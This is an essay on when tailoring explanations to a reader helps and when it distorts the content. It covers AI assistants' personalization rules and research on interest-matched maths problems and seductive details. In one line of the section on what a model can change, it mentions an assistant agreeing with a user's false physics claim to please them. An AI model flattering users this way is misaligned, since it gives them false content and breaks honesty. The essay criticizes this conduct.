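# When tailoring explanations to the reader helps, and when it distorts the content

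## What tailoring an explanation means, and what counts as distorting it

Tailoring an explanation means changing it to fit its reader. A teacher does it when she picks an example her class already knows, and a doctor does it when she leaves out Latin terms. AI assistants built on large language models now do it for many people, often without being asked. They can fit an answer to a reader's interests, schooling, past conversations and apparent identity.

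Much tailoring is harmless, and some of it may help people learn. It becomes a problem when it changes which claims the explanation makes. One reader can then get a wrong account, or two readers can get different parts of the right one. Because each reader normally sees only one version, neither can easily notice the problem.

### One law, two readers

Suppose a basketball fan and an art student each ask an assistant what Newton's third law of motion is. A correct answer has to carry four claims:

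1. Forces come in pairs.
2. The two forces in a pair are equal in size and opposite in direction.
3. They act on different bodies.
4. They act at the same time.

The fan might read, "When you jump for a rebound, your shoes push down on the floor. The floor pushes up on your shoes just as hard, for exactly as long. Every push has a partner like this. Your push acts on the floor and the floor's push acts on you, which is why you leave the ground." The art student might instead read about a stick of charcoal that presses on the paper while the paper presses back on it equally hard. The paper's push on the charcoal snaps the stick when she leans too heavily. Both versions can keep all four claims.

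Another version, "You slam the ball into the floor, and then the floor reacts by pushing it back up at you," is shorter and more vivid, but it contradicts the fourth claim. The ball moves down and then up, but the forces have no such order. While the ball touches the floor, each pushes on the other, and the two pushes grow and fade together. A fan who takes "and then" literally will believe there is a moment when the ball pushes on the floor and nothing pushes on the ball, which contradicts the first claim too. The traditional names for the two forces, "action" and "reaction", make this mistake easy.

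### Core content, presentation, distortion, fragmentation

The core content of an explanation is the claims, qualifications and links between them that every version needs to answer the question correctly. Here that means the four claims, plus the link that equal and opposite forces don't cancel out because they act on different bodies. Without that link, a reader can recite the law and still not understand how anything moves.

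Presentation covers wording, tone, length, order, examples and format, as long as changing them leaves the core content unchanged. Replacing the rebound example with the charcoal one is a change of presentation, but replacing it with a dribble also changed the content, because the new example introduced "and then".

A change made for a reader distorts the content if it makes a core claim false, drops it, alters its strength or invites a wrong inference. The dribble version makes a claim false. Leaving out "on different bodies" drops one, and writing that the forces are "usually about equal" weakens one. Wrong inferences are harder to spot because every sentence can be accurate. If the assistant describes a heavy centre bumping a small guard off his feet, the fan will probably conclude that the centre pushed harder. In fact, they pushed each other equally hard, and the guard moved more because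 he has less mass.

Fragmentation is a fault in a set of versions. Different readers get different parts of the core content, each correct on its own, but no reader gets the connected whole, or the readers lack a common account. Suppose the fan learns that forces come in equal and opposite pairs, and the art student learns that a push and its partner act on different bodies at the same time. Both versions are true, but the fan can't explain why the forces don't cancel, and the student doesn't know that they are equal. Checking either version only for errors won't reveal the gap, but checking it against the list of four claims or comparing the two versions will.

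Whether an explanation counts as distorted therefore depends on which claims are on the list, and the list depends on the question. "Why does my hand hurt when I slap the table?" needs fewer claims than "What is Newton's third law?" People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. A physicist could object that the fourth claim is itself a classroom simplification, since forces between distant charges take time to travel, and people still dispute whether useful but strictly false simplifications count as distortion. For bodies in contact, in school mechanics, the four claims are a fair standard.

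### What a model can change

It helps to separate six things that an assistant can adjust for a reader.

- Wording. "Push" for "force" does no damage here. "And then" for "while" does.
- Level, meaning how much the explanation assumes and how much detail it goes into. For a physics student, one line will do: at every instant, the force of A on B equals minus the force of B on A. That line holds all four claims, but only for somebody who can unpack it.
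- Examples, such as the rebound or the charcoal.
- Order. The explanation can open with the rule, or with the puzzle of why equal forces don't cancel.
- Selection of points: which claims go in at all.
- Stance, meaning which side the answer takes and how firmly. The third law leaves little room for this until a user announces that a truck hits a car harder than the car hits the truck. An assistant that agrees in order to please has slid into sycophancy.

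Changes to the first four can affect only the presentation, though the dribble example shows that they sometimes affect the content too. Changes to selection and stance directly affect the core content. Selection is also the most likely source of fragmentation, because leaving something out for a particular reader feels considerate.

### When the answer should differ

People can still need different answers to the same question. The usual limit on paracetamol for a healthy adult is 4 grams a day, but that amount could gravely harm a small child, whose dose depends on body weight. An assistant that gave the same number for both would be at fault. The same rule ties the dose to weight, age and health in every case, so the number has to change with the person.

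Giving different readers different answers is therefore not wrong in itself. The difference is justified if the fact about the reader affects which answer is correct or what the reader asked for. A reader's age affects the correct dose of a medicine, but a love of basketball doesn't affect whether forces act simultaneously. Sometimes the fact would matter if it were true, but the assistant has only guessed it. If the assistant assumes a fourteen-year-old is an adult because she writes well and gives her an adult dose, it is right to adjust for age but wrong about her age, and it would have been better to ask.

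### How an assistant comes to know its user

Such adjustments are based on a user profile, which is the information the model has been given or has retained about a user, including stated preferences, past conversations and personal traits.

Users state some of the information used to tailor explanations outright. In ChatGPT, they can choose a base style and tone and adjust warmth and emoji use in a settings menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. They can also write custom instructions, which are standing requests that apply to every conversation. Other information comes from memory, either as saved notes ("plays basketball", "is studying for a physics exam") or as material from earlier chats. The model picks up the rest from the conversation itself, through the user's vocabulary, spelling, dialect or way of framing a question.

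Usually, the model is the same for every user. The product adds the user's profile to the question as extra text, and the model answers from both. This lets researchers keep the question fixed and change only the profile. Users, however, may not know what text the model receives. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that they may be unaware of instructions OpenAI or a developer has added, and of which parts of a long conversation the model can still access.

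Profiles can also be wrong. Somebody who once asked about basketball tickets may have wanted them for a nephew.

### What developers say should stay fixed

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026; Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no later revision up to 24 November. Its approach to tailoring depends on which of five levels of authority OpenAI assigns to each instruction: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Only the last two matter much here. A user-level default holds until a user or developer explicitly changes it. Hints, including contextual cues and the user's history, are enough to override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

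OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats tone and style as guidelines but places truthfulness and objectivity at user level. These stronger defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. In the running example, a model that remembers the fan's hobby may use a rebound as an example without being asked. It may not change the fourth claim to make a better story about a dribble, unless the fan has asked for fiction such as a myth.

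The October revision keeps this arrangement and makes one part of it more precise. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules and let style follow people's preferences, but kept objectivity as a stronger default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. The 2025 version also made a broader commitment that personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", except for localization required by law. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the group of principles that contains this rule unchanged. OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, must follow the rule. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow it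 but doesn't require them to, so a company that builds a tutoring app on the same model has more freedom.

The new text also has a subsection on context and memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German trade site, summarizes. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is stale, misread or wrong for the audience. It should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. Inferred preferences never outrank explicit instructions of the same or higher authority. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

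That last aim is demanding, and it is in tension with another part of the guidance. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the model should work in remembered information "silently or naturally" where possible. A fan who gets a smooth basketball explanation may not realise that her history shaped it. KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalized an answer. That seems a weak check, because a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. She would learn more by comparing the answer with one produced without the profile.

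OpenAI sensibly lists depth, along with tone and format, among the things users can steer, but a shallower answer can lose a core claim. It is unclear whether a model that remembers a user's physics degree may skip "on different bodies", and published examples may not settle cases like that. Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the examples in the revised Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. One example that KIberblick relays looks like an easy case of this sort: a draft to colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy that the user once mentioned to the model.

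*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude, and plays a crucial part in Claude's training. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document runs to 84 pages and that its primary audience is Claude. Anthropic tries to instil its values by discussing the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. OpenAI's levels are more useful for judging tailoring because they separate tone from truthfulness, whereas an emphasis on character leaves more to judgement in the individual case.

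Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully match the Spec and gives several reasons, including that training can never cover every situation. Testing is needed to find out whether assistants keep the substance fixed.

### Effect sizes

Whether tailoring helps anyone learn is also a matter for experiments, and researchers usually report the result as an effect size, a difference between groups expressed in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In its commonest form:

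d = (average of the tailored group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If one class averages 75 points on a test, another averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the first class would score higher than about 69% of the second. The statistic g is d corrected for small samples. With 20 learners in total, the correction lowers 0.50 to about 0.48.

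Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare tests that use different scales. It also makes d depend on who took part, so the same five points give a d of 1 in a class whose standard deviation is only 5.

An effect size also reflects only what the test measured. Suppose half a class learns the third law from the dribble version and then takes a quiz on the size and direction of the forces. Those pupils may do as well as the others, or better if the basketball kept them reading. If they did better, the experimenter would report a positive d, even though every one of them could still believe that the floor pushes back only after the ball pushes it.

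## Experiments that match examples to learners' interests

Context personalization means setting a problem or example in a topic the learner already cares about, such as using basketball to explain Newton's third law. Researchers have tested it since the 1980s, mostly in school mathematics, which suits these experiments because they can change a problem's story without changing its equation.

### Why a familiar setting might help

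One explanation is that matched examples let a lesson build on what learners know. A basketball fan who keeps track of free throws, for instance, already has a feel for ratios. If this explanation is right, an example should help only when it uses something the learner knows from the hobby. Someone who likes basketball but never thinks about the numbers should gain little from a basketball example.

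Matched examples may also help because people attend more closely to a topic they enjoy and give up less easily. If so, mentioning basketball should be enough to help a fan, even if the example doesn't use any knowledge of the game. The benefit should also show up all through the work, for instance as less guessing.

A familiar setting may also make the situation easier to picture, as ticket sales are easier to picture than nitrogen in an asteroid. Before a student can write an equation for a story, she has to understand what is happening in it. Psychologists call this understanding a situation model. If this explanation is right, any familiar setting would help, whether or not she loves it. The gains should be largest where the original story is strange or hard to read, and they should come at the step where the student turns the story into mathematics.

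A review chapter by Walkington and Bernacki (2014), *Motivating Students by "Personalizing" Learning around Individual Interests*, considers how matching examples to students' interests could backfire. Interesting material may distract from the lesson, and a student who gets too much help may learn less in the long run. Because of the second risk, it matters a lot whether an experimenter tests students on the tailored problems or on ordinary problems later.

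### An early success that was hard to repeat

Cordova and Lepper published the best-known early demonstration in 1996. According to Clinton and Walkington (2019), in *Interest-enhancing approaches to mathematics curriculum design*, elementary-school pupils filled in questionnaires, and the experimenters put the pupils' own words into problems on the order of operations. These pupils did better on a later test than a control group. Pupils who could choose some incidental details of the problems also did better than those who had no choice.

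Later experiments with this fill-in-the-blank method mostly found little effect. Bates and Wiest (2004), in *Impact of Personalization of Mathematical Word Problems on Student Performance*, took ten textbook problems and gave fourth-graders some in their original form and some rewritten to include the pupils' interests. Walkington and Bernacki (2018), in *Personalizing Algebra to Students' Individual Interests in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, list this study among several that found little effect for what they call the "Mad Libs" style. In their own earlier work, a problem about the diagonal of the pop star Selena Gomez's closet interested pupils but hardly changed their performance. They also cite an analysis of a large sample of middle-school pupils using MATHia, a commercial tutoring program, in which interest-matched problems correlated with slightly worse performance, though the matching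 may not have caused it.

Walkington and Bernacki suggest that the early studies succeeded because it was a novelty in the 1990s for a computer to mention your name and your favourite food. That is a guess, but if it is right, the effect will not come back now that such personalization is common.

### Rewriting a whole unit of algebra

Candace Walkington published a more careful version in 2013. She drew on surveys and interviews in which students at the school described their interests and how they used numbers in them. Then 145 ninth-graders worked through a unit of Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a program that gives hints and feedback and picks problems based on what each student has mastered. The control group got the unit's 27 standard story problems, while the other group got versions matched to the topics they had rated highest in a survey. EdSurge's *Can Interest-Based Personalization Deliver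 Better Learning Outcomes* (2013) stresses that the mathematical structure of the problems stayed the same.

*Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction*, by Walkington and Sherman, includes a standard problem in which building a house costs an estimated $46.50 per square foot. In the versions rewritten to match learners' interests, $46.50 is the price of a football ticket, a concert ticket, a school yearbook or a video game. All the versions use the same equation, y = 46.50x.

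The hardest skill in the unit was writing an algebraic expression with both a slope (a rate of change) and an intercept (a starting amount). Students whose problems matched their interests wrote it correctly on the first attempt 51.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the control group. They were also better at naming the quantities and units in the story. On intermediate steps, such as solving for a particular value, their advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The average effect size over the unit was about d = 0.28.

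Students who had been given problems matched to their interests were still better at writing expressions in a later unit, after the matched problems had stopped. This is the experiment's best evidence that they had learned something, because easier stories could no longer have been helping them.

Walkington and Sherman found that matching problems to students' interests helped most when the original problem was about breaking crayons, trading wampum shells or nitrogen in an asteroid. When the original was about a phone bill or wages, the rewritten version was slightly harder, presumably because teenagers already think about money. Matching also helped more when the text was hard to read. These results fit the idea that a familiar setting makes the situation easier to picture, and fit less well with a general increase in motivation. However, the matched group also did less "gaming the system"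 (guessing rapidly or clicking through hints to get the answer), as expected if matching made students more interested.

The house problem shows a weakness in the design. The estimated average cost of a square foot of house is a harder idea than the price of a ticket, whether or not the learner likes football. So some of the benefit may have come from simpler stories. Walkington and Sherman adjusted for reading level and the advantage remained, but their formula uses features like word and sentence length, so it wouldn't capture this difference.

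Bernacki and Walkington (2018), in *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning*, extended the treatment to four units in the same kind of tutor, with 150 high-school students. Students given problems matched to their interests found them more interesting, and those who reported more interest worked more accurately and efficiently. The matched group also did better on ordinary classroom exams, and months later they reported more interest in mathematics itself. These results support the interest account more strongly than the first experiment did. The link between interest and accuracy is less secure than the exam result, because researchers can't randomly assign students to be interested, and students may enjoy problems because they can solve them.

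### Deep and surface matching

A problem can match a hobby in two ways. Surface matching changes the topic and nothing else. Deep matching builds the problem on how people really use numbers when they pursue the hobby. Walkington and Bernacki compared the two in a single unit of the algebra tutor, with the same equations and numbers in every condition. One problem had these versions:

- Standard: an inspector finds that two of every 300 light bulbs are defective.
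- Surface: an inspector for the video-game chain GameStop finds that two of every 300 shops sell defective products.
- Deep: a World of Warcraft player notices that two of every 300 monsters she defeats carry a rare treasure.

The tutor assigned 36 students to the standard problems, 35 to surface matching and 35 to deep matching. The groups wrote 65%, 75% and 70% of their expressions correctly on the first attempt, respectively. After adjustment for earlier grades and course, the two matched groups combined scored about 7 percentage points higher than the standard group. The p-value was 0.076, which means a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if matching had no effect. Overall, students given deep matching did no better than those given surface matching.

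Researchers also asked students to describe how they used numbers in each of ten interests. 22% mentioned something like a ratio or a rate, such as converting recipe measurements, 32% mentioned adding or comparing at most, and 45% reported simple counting at most. Compared with surface problems, deep problems raised correct first attempts by about 16 points for students in the top group and lowered them by about 16 points for students in the bottom group.

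For example, one problem stated that one of every five grass blocks a player hits in Minecraft gives seeds. Students who rarely thought about numbers in their hobbies sometimes wrote the equation the wrong way round, as if the seeds produced the grass. The statement is accurate, but someone who has never played could sensibly read it that way, because they don't know that players hit the grass to get the seeds.

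The pattern is plausible but needs replication. The interaction between depth and number use barely reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0499), and the top group had eight students in each of the two matched conditions. Walkington and Bernacki tried all their background measures before settling on this one, which they acknowledge raises the risk of a false positive. The unit was also the fourth in a larger trial of 155 algebra students at one school. That seems very likely to be the trial behind the four-unit results, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

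If this finding holds, it suggests a limitation of models that only swap nouns, which is a form of surface matching. Surface matching did no harm in this experiment, and it was the better choice for students who didn't think about numbers in their hobbies. But the earlier fill-in-the-blank studies suggest that swapping nouns often makes a problem more appealing without improving students' mathematics. Replacing "box" with "basketball" doesn't help a basketball fan use what they know about the sport to solve the problem.

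Examples that draw more deeply on a hobby carry a different risk, because the reader may not know the relevant part of it, and a user profile rarely records whether they do. Walkington and Bernacki also asked students how much they liked each topic, how much time they spent on it and how much they knew about it, but none of these answers predicted who benefited from matching. Assistants tend to remember details such as "likes Minecraft", which apparently don't predict whether a matched example will help.

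The depth of the matching doesn't explain all the results either. Cordova and Lepper got their result by replacing words, which is about as shallow as matching gets, and in the algebra tutor, the surface group did at least as well as the deep group.

### Who picks the topic

Clinton and Walkington tested whether it matters how problems are matched to students' interests. They assigned 223 middle-school students to one of four sets of story problems: matched to a survey of their interests, matched to a topic they chose, set in a random topic, or left in the original form. The benefits they report are for the students who chose a topic, who did better on the problem set and on a later test. An assistant that works from remembered interests is more like the survey condition than the choice condition, so this is a reason to ask a basketball fan whether she wants a basketball example before giving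 her one.

Giving learners still more control has drawbacks. In *The Effect of an Intervention Personalizing Mathematics*, Walkington, Bernacki and colleagues (2024) had students in middle school, high school and college write their own problems about popular culture and careers. In a randomized trial with 458 students, those who wrote problems learned more algebra than those who solved standard ones, after the researchers controlled for how much of the programme each student had completed. That adjustment is a weakness, because students who complete more of a programme tend to differ in other ways. The school students also enjoyed mathematics less after writing problems about popular culture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a favourite topic makes the work pleasant.

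### When language models write the problems

Walkington needed interviews and a lot of writing to produce four versions of 27 problems. A language model can produce a version for every pupil in seconds, and several groups have tried this in schools.

Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025), in *EDUMATH*, trained models to write word problems for grades 3 to 5 that fit a topic and a state curriculum standard. They gave pupils worksheets with one generated problem and one written by a person. At one school, 82 fourth-graders got generated problems on topics their teachers thought the class would like. At another, 12 pupils receiving extra help in mathematics got problems on their own interests.

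| | Solved human-written problem | Solved generated problem | Preferred generated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic chosen for the class | 68.2% | 70.6% | 64.0% |
| Topic chosen for each pupil | 73.7% | 68.4% | 94.7% |

The pupils liked the customized problems better, especially when the topic was their own, and solved both kinds about equally often. The percentages in the second row are imprecise because they come from only 19 worksheets, filled in by 12 pupils, and amount to 14 correct answers against 13. The two problems on a sheet also differed in more than topic. On one sheet, pupils added 25 and 20 milk bottles in the human-written problem, and 15 and 25 bones for Superman's dog in the generated one. The study is good evidence about what children prefer but provides little about learning, because nobody tested the pupils afterwards.

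Taşdelen and Bodemer (2025) got a more favourable result in *Generative AI in the Classroom*, where they gave elementary-school pupils material that a model personalized on the spot. Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, summarize the findings as higher motivation, interest and performance.

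In an earlier study, seventh-grade teachers who used ChatGPT to adapt problems spent much of their time and many of their prompts making the stories realistic by correcting numbers, quantities and other details. So the researchers built a system in which one model writes the problem and four AI agents check it for realism, fit to the age group, reading level and mathematical consistency with the original. Eight teachers used it to produce 212 problems for their classes.

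The teachers accepted 166 of them without changes. They requested 179 changes to the other 46. Only ten of these requests explicitly said that something was unrealistic, though another 20 changed a quantity or unit. One teacher asked whether you can have fractional blocks in the game Roblox, and another objected to a family eating seven and a half boxes of macaroni cheese. A few unrealistic details still reached the pupils, one of whom doubted that anybody makes eight sushi rolls a minute. The system ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

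The other complaint was that the topics didn't suit the pupils, which better models won't automatically fix. Teachers had chosen the topics for groups of pupils. Of 422 sets of pupils' comments, 160 described the topic as something they disliked or had nothing to do with, and only 83 described it as something they liked. A problem about Taylor Swift delighted one pupil, who was listening to her at that moment, and annoyed another, who can't stand her music. One pupil rejected the whole project, commenting, "I don't want to like math, this feels awful."

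One failure is more serious than these because it concerns the core content. A problem about circles reached the teacher as a generic proportion problem with no circles in it, and the teacher had to ask for them to be put back. The arithmetic may well have been correct, but a pupil could have solved the problem and enjoyed the topic without practising anything about circles.

### Google's rewritten textbook

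Learn Your Way, an experimental system from Google, comes closer to the explanations that assistants give, because it rewrites textbook passages as well as exercises. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) describes the process. A student picks a grade level and an interest from a short list. A model adjusts the reading level of the whole text, then selects the parts suited to personalization and rewrites only those parts to fit the interest. One published example is an explanation of Newton's third law, rewritten once for basketball and once for art. Unlike most assistants, the system highlights the passages it has personalized, so the reader can see where her interest has shaped the text.

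The rewritten text is then turned into slides, a narrated video, an audio lesson and a mind map. The main text also has quizzes with feedback, memory aids and illustrations. Education specialists rated the results for ten source texts, giving scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 on questions such as whether the content was faithful to the source. The overall experience averaged above 0.9 on every criterion. That is encouraging about accuracy, but a high average doesn't rule out an inaccurate passage that would mislead its readers.

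In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025), sixty students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area studied a chapter on the adolescent brain, half with Learn Your Way and half in an ordinary PDF reader. On a test straight afterwards, the Learn Your Way group averaged 9.2 out of 12 and the PDF group averaged 8.2. On a shorter test three to seven days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6. Calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, the effect size was about d = 0.5 on both tests.

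The p-value was 0.03 on both tests. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided significance tests, which count only differences in the direction they had predicted. With the more common two-sided test, the values would be close to 0.06. The Learn Your Way group also studied nearly nine minutes longer on average (31 minutes versus 22). A statistical check found no sign that study time explained the scores, but with 30 students in each group, it could easily have missed an effect.

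The larger problem is that the two groups differed in many ways at once. One had examples matched to its interests, text at its chosen reading level, shorter sections, quizzes, feedback and a choice of formats, while the other had only a PDF. All 30 students in the first group used the quizzes, and recalling material is a well-established way to remember it. The quizzes could therefore account for the entire gain, and could even have outweighed slight harm from the interest-matched examples. Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group that took quizzes, and the LearnLM Team acknowledges that some components may have had no effect.

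For one chapter, the package as a whole probably worked better than a PDF. But the trial can't show whether matching examples to interests helped anyone, or how much of the benefit would remain in an assistant that only rewrites the examples. Heldreth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a vocabulary app wrote personalized sentences and stories for its users, who were more motivated but learned no more words. To isolate the effect of the examples, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same quizzes, formats and reading level, and vary only the examples.

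### What has to stay fixed

In the algebra experiments with good results, the researchers changed the setting of the problems but kept the mathematical structure the same. They also chose the quantities carefully, basing many of the stories on what students had told them about their hobbies. These studies suggest that an assistant can also change the setting to suit the reader, as long as it preserves the structure of what she is learning and keeps the quantities realistic.

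There are strong reasons to keep a problem's mathematical structure fixed when matching it to learners' interests, since a circle problem rewritten without circles no longer teaches students about them. The case for keeping problems realistic rests more on argument, because, as Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues point out, no clear experiment has isolated how unrealistic problems affect learning. They think such problems stop students from using what they know and teach them that mathematics needn't make sense, which seems likely.

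Realistic numbers also matter in an explanation because readers take them as information, whereas a pupil can ignore an absurd number in an exercise. Suppose an assistant tells the basketball fan that a player jumping for a rebound pushes on the floor with 50 newtons, and that the floor pushes back equally hard. The explanation includes all the claims about the third law, but 50 newtons is about the weight of a small dog, which is too little force to lift a player off the ground.

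The structure of an explanation is also harder to specify than that of an algebra problem. A computer can check whether a rewrite has kept the equation y = 46.50x, but for the third law, somebody first has to write down the four claims and the link between them. Even in mathematics, checking the equation may not be enough, because a rewrite can keep a proportion but drop the circles, and a check on the answer alone would miss the change.

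## Experiments that add interesting but irrelevant detail

An assistant that knows a reader's hobby can build an example on it or only mention it in the answer. Psychologists call interesting material that is irrelevant to a lesson's point a "seductive detail", and they have tested its effect on learning since 1989.

In the basic experiment, researchers write a short lesson and randomly assign people to read it either on its own or with vivid but irrelevant facts added. Both groups then take the same test, which covers only the lesson. Most recent studies test both recall, by asking people what they remember, and transfer, by asking them to apply the lesson to a new problem.

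Garner, Gillingham and White ran the first of these studies. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) reports that 93% of the people who read the plain passage listed all its main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read the version with seductive details. That gap probably overstates the harm. The second version was nearly 40% longer, so people had more to remember. Garner and colleagues also asked for "just the really important information" without having indicated what was important, so some readers may have remembered a main idea and left it out.

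### The lightning lesson

Harp and Mayer (1998), in *How seductive details do their damage*, used a lesson on how lightning forms that became the standard material for this research. The lesson presents a chain of causes. Warm, moist air rises and condenses into a cloud. Raindrops and ice crystals fall and drag air down with them. The opposing air currents charge the cloud, negative charge gathers at the bottom, and that charge eventually rushes to the ground. The added photographs and captions, including one that calls swimmers "sitting ducks", are about what happens when lightning strikes.

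Harp and Mayer ran four experiments, with a total of 357 undergraduates according to *Seductive details*, an article by the training company Growth Engineering. Students who were given interesting but irrelevant details recalled less of the lesson and did worse on new problems.

*Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* (Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel, 2023) repeated the comparison online with a German translation. Sixty students got the lesson alone, which had 537 words and four line drawings. Another 58 got the same lesson plus five colour photographs with 229 words of captions. Everyone had six and a half minutes to read and then six minutes to write down what they had learned about how lightning forms. The students who got the lesson alone averaged 2.56 out of 9 points, and those who also got the photographs and captions averaged 1.77. The reported means and standard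 deviations give an effect size of about d = 0.5. The groups did not clearly differ on a multiple-choice transfer test, but that test was too unreliable to support a firm conclusion.

The second group had 43% more words to read in the same time, a problem Garner's passages also had. Some of the harm may come from the extra reading, regardless of how interesting the added words are.

### Why a photograph of a beach might hurt

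Suppose a student has just read that falling raindrops drag air down with them, and next on the page she sees a photograph of a beach and a warning to swimmers. The photograph may simply distract her, leaving her less time to read about the cloud.

Or she reads everything, but the passage about the beach interrupts the explanation. She has to keep the falling air in mind while she reads about swimmers, and by the time she reaches the opposing air currents, she no longer sees what caused them.

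Harp and Mayer instead favoured the explanation that the details activate the wrong prior knowledge. Readers organise new material around a schema, a structure of related things they already know. If the student decides that the page is about the dangers of lightning, she will organise what she reads around danger, and air currents don't obviously fit that topic.

The remaining explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can hold and relate only a few new things at once in working memory. Some of the load is intrinsic, meaning that the subject itself demands it. Six linked steps, for example, are harder than two. The rest is extraneous and comes from how the lesson presents the subject. Seductive details add extraneous load, and if the total is too high, the student can't put the steps together. This explanation overlaps with the others,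 since a distraction, an interruption or a wrong schema could each use up the student's working memory.

### Attempts to tell the explanations apart

In Harp and Mayer's experiments, putting all the irrelevant details at the beginning made the harm worse, and putting them at the end reduced it. This is hard to explain if the details do harm by interrupting, because details at the beginning don't break up the chain of causes. It fits well with the idea that the details give readers the wrong schema, because readers use what comes first to work out what the text is about. Numbering the steps in the chain didn't help, although it should have if interruptions were making readers lose their place.

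Kienitz and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by giving two more groups a note before they saw the photographs. Students told that the photographs were irrelevant and would not be on the test averaged 2.48, almost as much as students who never saw a photograph. Students asked to treat the formation of lightning and its consequences as separate topics averaged 2.09, which was not reliably better than the 1.77 of students who got photographs and no note. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that details do harm when readers think the details matter and process them deeply, and that interruption isn't the main cause.

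The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. By their own calculation, the comparison between 2.09 and 1.77 had only a 37% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. A note that the photographs won't be on the test should also help under any of the explanations, because students can then skip the photographs. Students asked to keep the topics apart reported spending 33% of their time on the photographs, compared with 22% for those who got no note, yet they recalled slightly more. So time spent on the details can't fully explain how they affect recall.

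A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025) gave 195 students a text on how coral reefs form, with digressions on the uses of coral. Putting the digressions in grey boxes and telling students they were a separate topic reduced the harm to transfer, and may have removed it. Adding that the boxes were irrelevant to the test made no significant further difference. The researchers suggest that a note adds little to captioned photographs because they already look separate from the lesson, whereas readers can easily mistake a digression in the same typeface for the next step. That seems plausible, though they say the result needs replication.

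The evidence on overload is mixed. In the lightning experiment, students who got photographs without a note reported more extraneous load, but their ratings didn't significantly predict what they recalled. Tislar and Steelman found no difference in reported mental effort. According to *Does high perceptual load assist in reducing the seductive details effect?* (2021), details did harm only under low perceptual load, when the material gave learners little to take in through the senses. If details hurt by overloading people, we would expect the harm under high load instead. Learners may have no attention left for the details when a page is busy.

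In contrast, a large 2026 meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, identifies extraneous load as the main mediator. Across the pooled studies, details were associated with higher load, and higher load with lower scores, a pattern that accounts for much of the harm. Pooling can reveal a link that single experiments are too small to detect. But researchers usually measure load by asking students afterwards, and students who failed to follow a lesson will probably call it confusing whatever the reason, so the load they report may be partly a result of poor learning as well as a cause of it.

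### How large the harm is

Three meta-analyses have quite different results. Tislar and Steelman report the figures for the two older ones, by Rey (2012) and Sundararajan and Adesope (2020). The third, from 2026, is by Cheng Chao, Wang Zhe and their co-workers. In the table, a positive number means the details did harm.

| Analysis | What it pooled | Outcome | Harm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
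| Rey | 34 studies | Recall | 0.30 |
| Rey | 21 studies | Transfer | 0.48 |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | 19 results | Recall only | 0.37 |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | 6 results | Transfer only | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | 43 results | Recall and transfer | 0.41 |
| Cheng, Wang and co-workers | 177 effects from 50 studies | All outcomes | 0.16 |

If the added details lower scores by 0.16 standard deviations, the average student who read the plain lesson would score higher than about 56% of those who read the lesson with details. If they lower scores by 0.41, that figure would be about 66%.

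The difference is probably due partly to when the studies in each analysis were published. Tislar and Steelman describe a 2019 special issue of a psychology journal with eleven papers on the subject. Five supported the effect, two found that details helped, two found no effect, and two didn't test it directly. An analysis that includes papers like these will find less harm than one that stops in 2012. Journals may also have been more willing to publish early studies that found an effect. Cheng, Wang and co-workers found that the estimate varied with sample size. This would be consistent with such a preference if the smaller studies found larger effects, but their abstract doesn't give the direction.

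One experiment often yields several effects, such as recall, comprehension and transfer scores from the same students. The 2026 analysis used a multilevel model, which allows for this instead of treating each score as a separate experiment. East China Normal University's *Associate Professor Wang Zhe and PhD Student Cheng Chao Publish High-Impact Research* (2026) gives the number of students as 20,683. That is surprisingly many for 50 studies, but it comes to about 117 for each of the 177 effects, a normal size for one experiment. The total may therefore count the same student several times, so it doesn't prove that the 2026 analysis covered nearly three times as many people as the 2020 one, which had 7,521.

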